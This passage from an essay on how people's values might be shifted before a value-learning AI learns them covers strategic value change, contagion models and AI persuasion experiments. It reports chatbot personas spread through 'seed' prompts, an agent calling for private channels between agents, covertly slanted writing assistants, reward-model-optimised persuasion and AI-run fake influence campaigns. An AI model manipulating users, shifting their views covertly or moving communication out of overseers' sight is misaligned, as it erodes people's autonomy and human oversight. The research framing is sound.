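| Lovers of the common become zealots | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Each group does better by becoming zealots, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0.5 when they could have had 0.8. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but it's harder to escape than most, because everyone who used to like the compromise now thinks it worthless, so nobody wants to go back to it. Two firms in a price war, by contrast, would still like to go back to higher prices.

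The two groups could agree beforehand not to change, but each would need a way to check on the other, and a group may be unable to see a change that the AI can see. It would help more if the AI rescaled everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1. A group that became zealots on its own would then exchange a certain 0.8 for a coin toss worth 0.5 on average, so neither group would have a reason to change first.

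Miller and colleagues describe a much worse race among AIs that compete for the resources they need to survive. If falling slightly behind is fatal and the AIs can't coordinate, they eventually give up nearly everything they originally cared about to influence one another. Human factions aren't in that position, because they can survive losing an argument about a riverside. They would come closer to it if an AI were about to make one irreversible decision about everything.

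### Changing values in self-defence

A group might also change its values to protect itself. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies, so it visibly gives itself an intense aversion to green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which produces more paperclips, as it originally wanted.

Researchers who study threats between AI systems call a similar device a surrogate goal. The agent adopts an extra aim, such as preventing anyone from making some useless object, and cares about it as much as about anything an enemy might threaten. Enemies then have reason to threaten to make the object. If they carry out the threat, the agent loses nothing it originally valued.

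Surrogate goals limit the damage when someone carries out a threat, but they don't reduce how much a victim will concede to avoid it. They would therefore do little for the 99% who face a spiteful minority in the imaginary parliament. The lottery there never takes place, so the 99% lose only what they concede, and they would concede just as much to prevent the useless object as to prevent the torment. A sincere fanatic might also reject the substitute, since he wants people to suffer.

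Another defence is to develop a strong dislike of giving in to blackmail, so that nobody bothers to try it. But Miller and colleagues find blackmail hard to define. Holding out for $80 of the $100 looks something like blackmail, whereas asking for $50 seems reasonable, and so does a barista's refusal to sell a latte for less than $3.95. A faction that trained itself never to yield to unfair demands might well come to see most demands as unfair, which to everyone else in the town would look much like the hardening the defence was supposed to prevent.

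### Could a real group manage it?

People can't usually change what they want just by deciding to. Hating the compromise might be useful, but that doesn't give a resident a reason to think it's bad, and if she still finds it quite pleasant, she will struggle to hate it. But people can often change themselves indirectly. Pascal advised those who wanted to believe in God to start by behaving like believers, taking holy water and having masses said. Some people who don't much like children decide to have one because they expect to love their own. A resident could spend her evenings with people who despise the compromise and stop talking to those who defend it. After a year she might well despise it too, although neither she nor the group could count on that.

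She also has a reason to leave the work to others. In the earlier example with the scaled utilities, the 60 residents who want houses win if 14 of them come to rate the compromise at 0. All 60 get the houses, but only the 14 spend a year learning to detest something they used to like. Her change affects the outcome only if exactly 13 others change, so only then does she have a selfish reason to do it. She could also pretend to her friends that she had changed, and they might not find out, although the AI would. Churches, armies and political movements face the same problem and often overcome it by making devotion enjoyable and noticing who stays away.

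A group that succeeds may still lose what it set out to protect. The 300 residents now love their one exact plan rather than the common itself. If a surveyor discovers that the plan's drains will turn the common into a swamp, the residents will still want the drains.

Miller and colleagues show how several sensible changes can lead to the same kind of disaster. An AI that wants only paperclips and an AI that wants only thumbtacks form an alliance, and both agree to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their new values, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than all the paperclips they would lose, so they agree. The AI that once wanted only paperclips now wants to rid the universe of them, and it consented to every step. Miller and colleagues suggest that when it first changed its values,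 it should have also made itself refuse any later change that its original values would reject. People have no reliable way to add such a condition to their own minds.

The group could plan to change back once the AI had acted. But members who had come to hate the compromise would have the same reason to refuse the antidote as Gandhi has to refuse the pill. Miller and colleagues consider an AI that tries to avoid this problem by hiding a virus in itself to restore its old goals later, and they expect the changed AI to search for the virus. If the AI that runs the town consulted the residents every year, the group might also lose whatever it had won by changing back.

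An AI that could read a whole brain would probably find the members' memories of planning this. An AI that only watched people's choices would have more trouble detecting the plan, because a few hundred people growing more committed to a cause looks like an ordinary political movement. Detection would protect the other residents only if the designers had told the AI what to do about such changes.

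### What might make it easier

For now, groups have to rely on education, ritual, and commitments such as vows or living apart from people who disagree. These methods take years and work unevenly. The group also has to guess the aggregation rule well in advance, because the rule determines which change would benefit the group.

Drugs can already change what people want. Weight-loss drugs, for example, reduce appetite. But no existing drug makes people care about a particular riverside. More speculatively, future drugs might strengthen an attachment the user chooses, and genetic engineering might make children more stubborn or more loyal, although the group would have to wait for them to grow up.

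Uploads, which are human minds copied into software, would change the situation most if anyone could edit their values. A group would need only one volunteer. It could edit a copy of her mind, delete the copy's memory of the plan and make thousands more copies from it. If each copy counted as a person, they would be Shulman and Bostrom's voting-clones with improved bargaining positions. The volunteer herself could preserve the old values, much as the firm's owner does when she hires a manager who loves sales. Free riding would no longer matter, and neither would the difficulty of changing one's own mind. But the group's rivals could do the same just as quickly. Nobody has yet copied a human mind into a computer, and nobody knows how to find and strengthen a particular value in one, such as a love of riverside commons.

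## Can values spread like infections?

A group that changes its own values on purpose has to agree on a plan and stop its members from leaving the work to others, but a contagious value can spread without any such coordination. If residents who come to love the riverside common tend to win over their friends, and seldom stop loving it themselves, love of the common will slowly spread through the town. The AI will then learn that value from the residents, although nobody set out to teach it.

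The biologist Richard Dawkins made the best-known case that ideas can spread like infections. In 1976 he coined the word "meme" for a piece of culture that passes from mind to mind by imitation. His essay *Viruses of the Mind* (1991, first printed in 1993) compares some memes to computer viruses. A useful program spreads because people have tried it and it works, whereas a virus spreads because it contains an instruction to copy it, which computers carry out. Dawkins thought that human minds are almost as susceptible, since people copy each other fairly accurately and often do as they are told, especially as children.

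Chain letters are a simple example. In *The Power of the Meme Meme*, Susan Blackmore recalls sentences that readers sent to the writer Douglas Hofstadter. The shortest was "Copy me!", while others threatened a curse on anyone who refused or promised three wishes.

Dawkins's main example was religion. Some faiths send believers out to recruit, and he described television evangelists who ask for money so that they can persuade more people to send money. Leaving can be risky, because believers may turn on apostates, who have given up the faith, and on heretics, who hold a slightly different version of it. Believers may also learn that doubt is wrong and that believing without evidence is virtuous. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to ignore objections to any part of the faith, including the ban on doubt. Dawkins expected ideas like these to travel in "gangs" whose members protect one another.

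Dawkins admitted that people sometimes recover from these mental viruses. The philosopher Anthony Kenny, for instance, left the Catholic priesthood because he could no longer accept the contradictions he saw in its doctrine. Dawkins also did not count scientific ideas as viruses. They may spread as fast as measles, but he thought they do so because they have passed demanding tests.

### Winning people and keeping them

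Epidemiologists have a simple model for diseases that people can catch, recover from and catch again. It also works for values that people can adopt and drop. If *h* is the share of the population that holds the value, then

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \beta h(1-h) - \frac{h}{D}$$

Here β is the number of people a holder would convert each year if nobody else held the value yet, and *D* is the number of years she keeps it on average. The factor 1 − *h* is there because holders can't convert people who already agree with them. Multiplying β by *D* gives *R*, the number of people the first holder converts before she gives the value up. If *R* is below 1, the value dies out. If it is above 1, the share of holders settles at

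$$h = 1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

Suppose that each person who loves the common would convert 0.3 people a year and keeps loving it for 5 years. *R* is then 1.5, and a third of the town ends up loving the common. If people loved it for 10 years instead, *R* would be 3 and the share would be two thirds. Under majority rule, the common would lose in the first case and win in the second, even though its supporters are equally persuasive in both. A ban on doubt would have this effect by making supporters slower to change their minds.

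A value that people rarely drop can even drive out a more convincing one. For example, people with a rival devotion to the houses might each convert 0.5 others a year when everyone else is open to persuasion, but stay open-minded themselves and drop the value after 4 years on average. Its *R* is 2, so on its own it would spread to half the town. But if two thirds of the residents already love the common and refuse to reconsider, only a third are left to persuade. Each holder of the rival value then converts about 0.17 people a year, or 0.67 before dropping it, so the rival dies out. This assumes that nobody who loves the common can be persuaded directly to love the houses instead. If they could be, the rival value could survive and might even win.

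Starting from 1% of the town, the value that people keep for 10 years takes about 21 years to reach half its final share. Doubling β instead of *D* would produce the same final share but get halfway there in about 10 years. A contagious value that spread this slowly would matter a good deal to an AI that kept learning what people wanted. It would hardly matter to an AI that learned this only once, next year, unless the value had already been spreading for decades.

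The equation is the same whether or not the value is good. The campaign against slavery also relied on people who recruited others and stayed committed for decades. So the model shows how a value could spread without merit, but showing that a particular value did so requires other evidence.

### Do people catch values?

Critics of memetics, the study of memes, doubt that culture copies itself the way viruses do. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000) that two cultural items can be very similar and causally linked without one being a copy of the other. To be a copy, the second item must also inherit from the first the features that make them similar. For example, your laugh may set off mine and sound much like it, but I didn't learn how to laugh from you.

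In *The Trouble with Memes*, the anthropologist Scott Atran argues that people rarely copy culture faithfully. They rebuild what they hear to suit how their own minds work. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) call this "cultural attraction" in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* and think it resembles natural selection only in certain circumstances.

This is a problem for Dawkins's expectation that mind viruses will evolve to spread better, since evolution can't refine a trait that changes at every step. It is less of a problem for the contagion model, which requires only that holding a value makes one's neighbours more likely to hold it, and which would also work for laughter. But Sperber's point may affect whether a change is genuine. If a friend's remark only triggered a fondness for open water that a resident was already disposed to feel, the new value seems more her own than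 if she had absorbed his.

It is also hard to say what counts as one value. Dawkins thought it didn't much matter whether we call a whole religion a virus or apply the word to each of its parts. But three residents may want the common kept for different reasons: one loves its birds, another's father fished there, and a third hates builders. An AI can count them all as wanting the common kept, but someone measuring a contagion has to decide whether they caught the same value.

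Another objection, from the psychologist Hugo Mercier, is that people aren't very easy to infect. In *How Gullible Are We?*, Mercier (2017) reviews experiments suggesting that people check a message against what they already believe, judge whether its source is competent and well-meaning, and weigh its arguments. According to an interview by 80,000 Hours, he thinks that people are too hard to influence rather than too easy, and that mass persuasion almost never changes public opinion much. *Book Review*, an essay on Mercier's later book at the site Traditions of Conflict, agrees that people resist new ideas but argues that he underestimates how well self-interested manipulators can do.

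If Mercier is right, β is usually small. But his argument may also imply that *D* is large, because a person who rejects whatever clashes with her existing views will be hard to convert and, once converted, hard to convert back. Plausibility checks probably also work better on the rumour about the builders than on the loyalties from the summer camp, which may involve no factual claim to check. The evidence on how far outsiders can deliberately shift values is a separate matter, because a campaign can spend money and choose its targets, whereas a contagion spreads only through people who already hold the value.

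### When one contact isn't enough

The basic model assumes that a single contact can convert someone. In an experiment published in 2010, the sociologist Damon Centola placed members of an online health community in either clustered networks, where a person's contacts were also connected to each other, or random ones. Each member could see what a few assigned "health buddies" were doing. About 54% of people in the clustered networks registered for a health forum, compared with 38% in the random ones. A disease would normally spread faster through a random network, which has more shortcuts. But people often wanted to see several contacts register before they did so themselves, and this was more likely to happen in a cluster.

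Researchers call this complex contagion, and *Impact of Repeated Exposures on Information Spreading in Social Networks* warns that traditional epidemic models don't suit it. A crude correction is to suppose that a resident adopts a value only after meeting two holders. The rate of conversion then depends on *h*² instead of *h*:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = b h^2(1-h) - \frac{h}{D}$$

If *b* is 1 and people keep the value for 5 years, the value dies out if fewer than about 28% of residents hold it, and climbs to about 72% if more do. If they keep it for 10 years, the tipping point falls to about 11% and the final share rises to 89%. Being hard to drop still helps the value spread, but a few enthusiasts scattered through the town would fail to spread it. They would do better to gather somewhere like the summer camp, where they could be a majority, and spread the value from there.

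*Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* (2025) describes another experiment in which Centola found something like a tipping point. Groups of 20 to 30 people first settled on a shared name for an image. A committed minority could then overturn that convention if it made up roughly a fifth to a quarter of the group.

Evidence from outside the laboratory also supports complex contagion. Sprague and House (2017), in *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data*, found that it explained online fads better than simple contagion did, and used it to predict when the ALS Ice Bucket Challenge would peak and how long it would last. But researchers disagree about what kind of repetition matters. *Exercise contagion in a global social network*, a study of runners, describes rival theories about whether influence depends on hearing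 from separate social circles or on sharing many friends with the person exerting it.

All these studies measured behaviour, and most of it asked little of people, such as picking a name for an image or enduring a bucket of ice water. Centola expects more demanding behaviour to need more reinforcement. Changing what one cares about most is presumably more demanding still, so deep values may spread more slowly than fads, and mainly within close communities. This is an inference from the experiments, and nobody has tested it on the sort of values an AI would be asked to act on.

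### Other people's mind viruses

People rarely say they have a mind virus themselves. Dawkins used the idea against religion, and Elon Musk has popularised the phrase "woke mind virus" for politics he dislikes. We are tempted to explain our own views by the reasons for them and our opponents' views by how they spread. Dawkins proposed testing whether people hold an idea because of evidence, but that test is hard to apply to a fundamental value, since no experiment shows that a riverside common is worth loving.

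Percival, in *Dawkins and Incurable Mind Viruses?*, replied that Dawkins underrated the role of truth and logic in deciding which ideas survive. He concluded that some of the supposed symptoms of infection are rather weak protection against criticism and that others are virtues. He also thought that Dawkins relied on a crude demand for justification that could just as well be called a mind virus. This seems partly right, because a refusal to abandon one's principles under pressure can look like integrity to a friend even when an opponent sees it as a symptom.

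A recent example is successionism, the view that it would be good, or at least fitting, for AI to replace humanity. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit asks why this view might spread, setting aside whether it is true. He suggests that people who build AI while knowing the arguments that it could be disastrous are uncomfortable, because almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. Believing that they are helping to create humanity's worthy heirs would relieve this discomfort. Such an ideology can draw on existing ideas, such as that AIs are our children or that progress is inevitable.

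Kulveit's explanation is plausible, but he quotes people who hold such views without giving evidence that discomfort led them to those views. He also says he thinks successionism is false and dangerous. A successionist could similarly argue that people oppose AI because doing so relieves the sadness of becoming obsolete, another tension on Kulveit's list. Explanations like these don't show which side is right. But if successionism did spread for the reasons he gives, an AI that learned people's values afterwards might conclude, accurately, that many of them were content to be replaced.

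Kulveit adds that AIs can now carry such ideas too. A chatbot persona that claims to be conscious and to need protection may attract users who then help it spread. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry more broadly that people will lose influence over culture as AI takes over more of the work and thinking behind it. An idea might then spread because AI systems pass it on readily, even if few people would have repeated it to each other.

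### Spirals, seeds and spores

The fullest account of ideas passing between people and chatbots is Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and recorded 115 cases. In a typical case, someone talks at length with ChatGPT, usually the GPT-4o model, until it takes on a persona that claims to have awakened. The user then posts the persona's manifestos, which are often about spirals, recursion and the rights of AIs. Many users also share "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, or "spores", which store enough information about a particular persona to revive it elsewhere. When Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, a newer model, they worked about half the time.

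Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025, a surge in April and a decline in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. OpenAI brought the model back within days, after users campaigned for it. Lopez guessed that there were between 2,000 and tens of thousands of cases in all.

The reports are good evidence that an idea can travel from a chatbot to a person, onto the internet and into another chatbot, but they can't show how contagious it is. Estimating *R* requires knowing how many people came across a seed and how many of them spread it. A search of Reddit posts mostly finds people who spread it.

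Much of the surge may have come from a common cause rather than contagion. Lopez attributes it mainly to a ChatGPT update in late March and thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases. Some users were upset to find their private discoveries on other people's pages. This explanation is closer to Sperber's view than to Dawkins's, since the same model, given similar prompts, may produce the same spirals without anyone passing them on.

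One reader objected that the users resembled people giving humanitarian aid to beings they believed were suffering, and that hosts don't usually consent to their parasites. Lopez answered that consent makes no difference to whether a persona behaves like a parasite. The same reader wanted to know what the users believed and why they posted, because nobody can predict which persona will spread without knowing that. Another said that Lopez had no data for the claim that most cases were parasitic, and several thought that the impulse came from the users, whose half-formed ideas the chatbot amplified. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a pseudonymous reply, praises the fieldwork but rejects two of the essay's claims as loaded and wrong.

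For a value-learning AI, it may not matter much whether the chatbot influenced the user or the user influenced the chatbot, because a user who has come to care deeply about AI rights does care about them in either case.

In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas tries to draw testable predictions from the comparison with parasites. He argues that what spreads is a pattern of ideas and the persona is only a symptom, so a sincerely kind persona could still belong to a harmful pattern. A pattern that depends on a long private relationship should do the user little damage, because it depends on the user continuing to function. One that spreads by getting people to post online can do more damage and still spread, and one that spreads through the training data of future models depends on the user only until the text carrying it has been uploaded. Douglas expected to see distinct strains by late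 2026, and said that if everything still looked much the same by then, it would count against strong selection.

Nobody seems to have made the measurements that would settle this. There are anecdotes. For example, a reader found an agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that was calling for private channels between agents and signing its posts with the alchemical symbol for fire, which Lopez's personas often use. One shared symbol is very weak evidence that the agent descended from those personas, particularly if the personas can arise independently.

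### Would extrapolation cure it?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) considers what people would want if they knew more, which would remove some contagious values. A sect member who stays because she thinks deserters go to hell might leave if she knew there was no hell. Yudkowsky also discusses a case that resembles a ban on doubt. Fred insists that a diamond is in box A, refuses to consider that he might be wrong, and won't discuss what should happen if he is. If he would still be indignant to find the box empty, Yudkowsky calls his volition "muddled", and CEV gives muddled wishes less weight.

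But Fred is muddled because the box can turn out to be empty. Someone who loves the common for its own sake, and has learned never to question that love, will not be surprised in this way. Her wish is strong and consistent, so under Yudkowsky's guidelines it would count for more than her neighbours' hesitant ones.

A devout resident might also object to the procedure. CEV lets people rule out desires they don't want counted, so she could ask the AI to leave out her doubts. If the AI agrees, the ban on doubt survives extrapolation, but if it refuses, it overrules her decision about which parts of her own mind should count.

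*Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI*, a January 2024 memo by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes a value system that forbids its holders to consider any other. According to the memo, such a ban doesn't really work today, because people are bad at obeying their own values and look at forbidden ideas anyway. An extrapolated person who had become more as she wished to be might no longer have that useful weakness, so making people more consistent could strengthen the ban.

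CEV simulates conversations between people, partly so that they can make each other nicer, but these conversations could also spread other contagious values. In the simple model, a value that people keep for 10 years and that 100 of the town's 10,000 residents hold at the start would reach about 30% of them after 20 simulated years and 66% after 50. An attacker could therefore convert only 100 people before the AI arrived and rely on the simulation to spread the value further. This assumes that better-informed people would catch and drop values at the same rates as now, which is doubtful, but nobody knows how those rates would change.

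Yudkowsky saw part of the problem when he wrote that CEV may judge some memetic dynamics to be "not worth extrapolating", such as seeking out the most appealing trash-talk TV show. But it is hard to choose who should judge. If the extrapolated people do, some of them may already hold the value in question and will think it worth extrapolating. The AI could instead ask everyone before the simulation begins, while few people hold the value, but most people in 1700 might have judged the campaign against slavery not worth extrapolating either.

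The memo describes a similar conflict between avoiding bad values and finding better ones. It calls a value system a "trap" if merely considering it would give a person a more than 50% chance of permanently adopting it, and if it is at most 1% as good as the values she would reach through perfect reflection. Someone who considered five traps would have less than a 1 in 32 chance of escaping them all, if the chances were independent. Yet people who refuse to consider unfamiliar values may never find better ones than they have. To find those safely, they would need to tell the traps from the good ideas without considering either, and the good ideas will probably be contagious too.

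## How far can outsiders shift people's values on purpose?

An outsider who wants to change people's values can try different messages and keep funding a campaign that isn't persuading people. In 2018 the computer engineer Wei Dai warned that AI would give people a strong incentive to change each other's values. He expected many AIs to serve different owners, each of whom could gain by using AI this way even if others lost more than the owner gained.

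Dai thought attackers would have an easier job than defenders. An attacking AI can check whether a person has accepted a new value, so it can learn by trial and error what works. A defending AI can't learn this way, because nobody knows how to tell manipulation from useful information. People could protect themselves by refusing all outside contact, even with neighbours who might be repeating what another AI had told them, but they would lose most of their chances to improve their values.

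He also expected people with simple, fixed aims to have an advantage over people who are unsure what matters. Suppose a developer wants only to build houses on the riverside common, while a resident is torn between houses and birds. The developer can tell his AI to block every message that might change his mind. The resident can't safely do the same, because she might block an argument she would have been glad to hear.

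One reader saw this as another way for rival AIs to do harm, like an arms race, and thought it more important to avoid the rivalry itself. Dai answered that AIs might end a rivalry by merging, but the terms would reflect how strong each side was beforehand, so uncertain people would still do badly. Another reader argued that careful reasoning should warn people when somebody is exploiting their intuitions. Dai agreed that it often does when the manipulator is human, though he suggested Nazism and cults as exceptions. He doubted that it would work against more powerful manipulation. The reader still found the danger less obvious than Dai did, because human reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the ones it evolved in.

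Someone also asked why an AI that shared Dai's values wouldn't share his objection to corrupting people. Dai admitted that he might be willing to manipulate people whose values were very likely wrong, especially if they were trying to do the same to him. So a contest like this could start between groups that each believe they are only defending themselves.

Dai was arguing about incentives and had no measurements of how far a skilled persuader can move people. Researchers now have many such measurements, though most concern opinions rather than values.

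### Persuasion by argument

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss political issues with AI models. The models argued for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by almost 12 points compared with a control group. Giving the models personal details about the participant added less than half a point. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims.

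The same study tested something close to the trial and error that Dai described. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would change a person's opinion, then used it to choose among a chatbot's possible replies. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two open-source models, making the smaller one about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points for the commercial models. Dai was right that an AI can optimise for changing minds, but the gains so far have been modest.

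In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AIs with skilled people in 18,978 text conversations. Ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters by 8.3 and AIs by about 13. The researchers had paid the debaters, who included four world champions and had chosen the issues, to prepare for about eight hours. When 43 of the debaters came back after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they did only slightly better, and the improvement could have been due to chance.

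The AIs seem to have won by making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the speed and length of a human's messages, they made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence, compared with a conversation about something unrelated.

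Most of these changes didn't last. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from the later study, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also couldn't detect any effect on a new donation after four and a half months. The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the change fades within weeks while a small part remains for much longer.

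The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes experiments in three countries where short conversations with AI changed which candidates voters preferred, with some of the change lasting more than a month. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) directly compares chatbots with ordinary campaign advertisements and concludes that chatbots can be a powerful alternative.

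How much a small lasting shift matters to a value-learning AI depends on how close the decision is. Suppose the town's AI averages residents' ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, where anything above 50 means houses. If the average is 51 and the faction's AI talks to everybody ten months beforehand, a shift of 1.9 points brings it down to 49.1 and saves the common. If the average is 60, the same campaign doesn't change the decision. But if the faction knows when the ratings will take place and talks to everybody that morning, a shift of 12.9 points brings the average down from 60 to 47.1 and saves the common, even if the change in opinion would have faded within weeks.

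That would require the whole town to have the conversation. People in these experiments had signed up for paid research, and in both papers Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would spend so long arguing with an AI in ordinary life. The developer could also use an AI of his own, and the two campaigns might largely cancel out.

### Persuasion without argument

People may be easier to reach through tools they already use. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the US to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to favour one side.

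In a survey afterwards, 45% of people whose writing assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The effect was small (0.22 standard deviations), and an assistant that criticised social media had a similar effect in the other direction. Few people noticed the slant, and even when the assistant contradicted their own views, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

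The assistants changed what people wrote roughly twice as much as they changed the opinions people gave later. An AI that used people's posts to learn what they wanted would therefore overestimate how much their minds had changed.

Jakesch and colleagues studied a single topic, which they chose because few people have entrenched views on it, and asked about people's earlier opinions only after the task. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues addressed both weaknesses in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), which reports two experiments with 2,582 people. The first concerned standardised testing in schools. In the second, the researchers measured opinions weeks before people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users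 think about important topics* that the assistant in the first experiment shifted opinions by almost half a point on a five-point scale, and that it affected even the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of its suggestions.

Reading the assistant's arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so new information can't explain all of the change. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) offers a partial explanation, based on 19 interviews and records of 1,291 writing sessions. People using an assistant spend much of their time judging its suggestions, which leaves less time to think of their own ideas. They still feel in full control because they can edit every word.

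Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift. This is discouraging for CEV, because learning that a tool had influenced them didn't lead these people to undo the influence. However, CEV would give them far more information and more time to think. The researchers also measured only short-term effects, so the shift may have faded by itself.

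The order of search results can also shift people's opinions. In one experiment from *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a replication of earlier work, people searched for information on whether people are born gay or choose to be. The number who favoured the side that the results supported rose from 135 to 159.

Such small shifts could matter because so many people use the same few tools. Mor Naaman, who worked on both writing-assistant studies, told Science News that just 20,000 people in Pennsylvania might be enough to change the result of an election (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*).

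### From opinions to values

Many of these shifts may come from new beliefs, which extrapolation could correct if they were false. A value learner would have much more trouble with a lasting change in what people care about, and researchers have rarely tried to produce one in experiments.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measures people's general priorities in life. Two hundred adults gave advice on a series of dilemmas and answered a questionnaire about their values after each one. Before advising on one of the dilemmas, some discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the rest read a fixed response written by AI. The conversations moved people's priorities towards personal concerns, but only temporarily. The chatbots weren't trying to change anyone's values, so the study doesn't show what a determined persuader could do.

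Experiments in which the chatbot was meant to influence people found longer-lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people's moral judgments shifted about 9% in the direction the chatbot was meant to push them. After a neutral conversation, they shifted 2% the other way. Two weeks later the figures were 16% and 3%, but the study had only about 50 participants, and the later difference was barely statistically significant. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), which had 400 participants, talking with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations, and was just as large two weeks later.

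*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) studied chatbots that favour either utilitarianism, which judges actions by their results, or deontology, which holds that some actions are wrong whatever their results. The chatbots shifted people's moral inclinations, and the shifts lasted. The paper suggests that someone who becomes more utilitarian may not move in any one direction on policy, because her views will depend on what she thinks each policy would achieve. A survey of policy opinions could therefore miss a change in values.

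These changes may last longer than the shifts in political opinion, which had mostly faded within a month, but two weeks isn't long enough to tell. People might also answer a questionnaire about morality differently for a while without caring about anything new.

Outside the laboratory, adults' values usually change little. Taciano Milfont and colleagues (2016) followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years and reported that people who put more weight than others on a value such as tradition or openness generally still did so at the end. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) examined American surveys that questioned the same people three times over four years. Answers that changed usually drifted back, as if each person had a settled view and expressed it a little differently each time. The main exceptions included prominent public issues such as gay rights.

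Nobody was making a special effort to change any particular person in these panel studies, so the results don't show that such an effort would fail.

### What governments have achieved

The strongest evidence that outsiders can change values comes from places where governments controlled schools and news for years. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) compared East and West Germans after reunification, using surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked who should provide for people when they are ill, old or out of work. East Germans were more likely to say the state, even after the researchers allowed for differences in income, and the gap was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longer. The gap was shrinking, but the researchers estimated it would take 20 to 40 years to close. They attributed about a third of the expected change to younger people replacing older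 ones, and the rest to individuals changing their minds.

The division of Germany was an imperfect experiment. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann (2020) found that the two regions already differed before the war, for example in the size of the working class. About a fifth of East Germans also left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked communism were presumably the most likely to go. It is also unclear how much of the remaining difference the government produced on purpose. East Germans may have come to expect the state to look after them because it did, regardless of what they had learned about socialism at school.

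A Chinese textbook reform offers a better test of deliberate influence. Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University. Because provinces introduced the new textbooks in different years between 2004 and 2010, the researchers could compare students who had used them with students who had just missed them. Government documents stated which views the reform was supposed to encourage, and the reform often moved students towards those views. Students who had used the new books thought better of China's government and were more sceptical of free markets. Evidence that they also behaved differently was mixed, and students at an elite university may not be typical.

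Nazi Germany is a more extreme case. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 and found that, half a century after the regime fell, people who had grown up under it were still much more anti-Semitic than Germans born earlier or later. The increase was greatest among people from districts that had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914.

These findings make the faction's summer camp look more dangerous than its rumour about the builders. They also show that the governments needed years of access to children, control over what people read and heard, and often punishment for those who objected. A faction with a year to prepare has none of this. If an AI learned people's values next year, the lasting changes it found would mostly come from work that governments, churches and families began decades ago, many of them without meaning to influence an AI.

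The experiments with chatbots are short and mostly measure opinions, while the studies of governments cover many years but look at institutions unlike any chatbot. Nobody has measured what happens when an AI talks to someone every day for ten years, trying to change what she cares about, which is the case that matters most for value learning. The AI might change her values as much as a school can, or its effects might keep fading as those of the political arguments did. A proper experiment would take a decade, and researchers could hardly justify doing it to children.

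### Fake crowds

An outsider can also use AI to create the appearance of a crowd. In 2024 OpenAI said it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its models and were run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. None had gained much of an audience. A year later Anthropic described a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas on social media. The personas had contact with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. By 2026, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, covert operations and political campaigns were reportedly using AI to hold text conversations with voters.

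A campaign can reach many people without changing their minds. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied a Russian campaign on Twitter during the 2016 American election, before such campaigns could use chatbots. They surveyed about 1,500 Americans more than once and worked out which of them had probably seen the posts. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of these users were already strong Republicans. They found no meaningful link between seeing the posts and changes in people's attitudes or votes.

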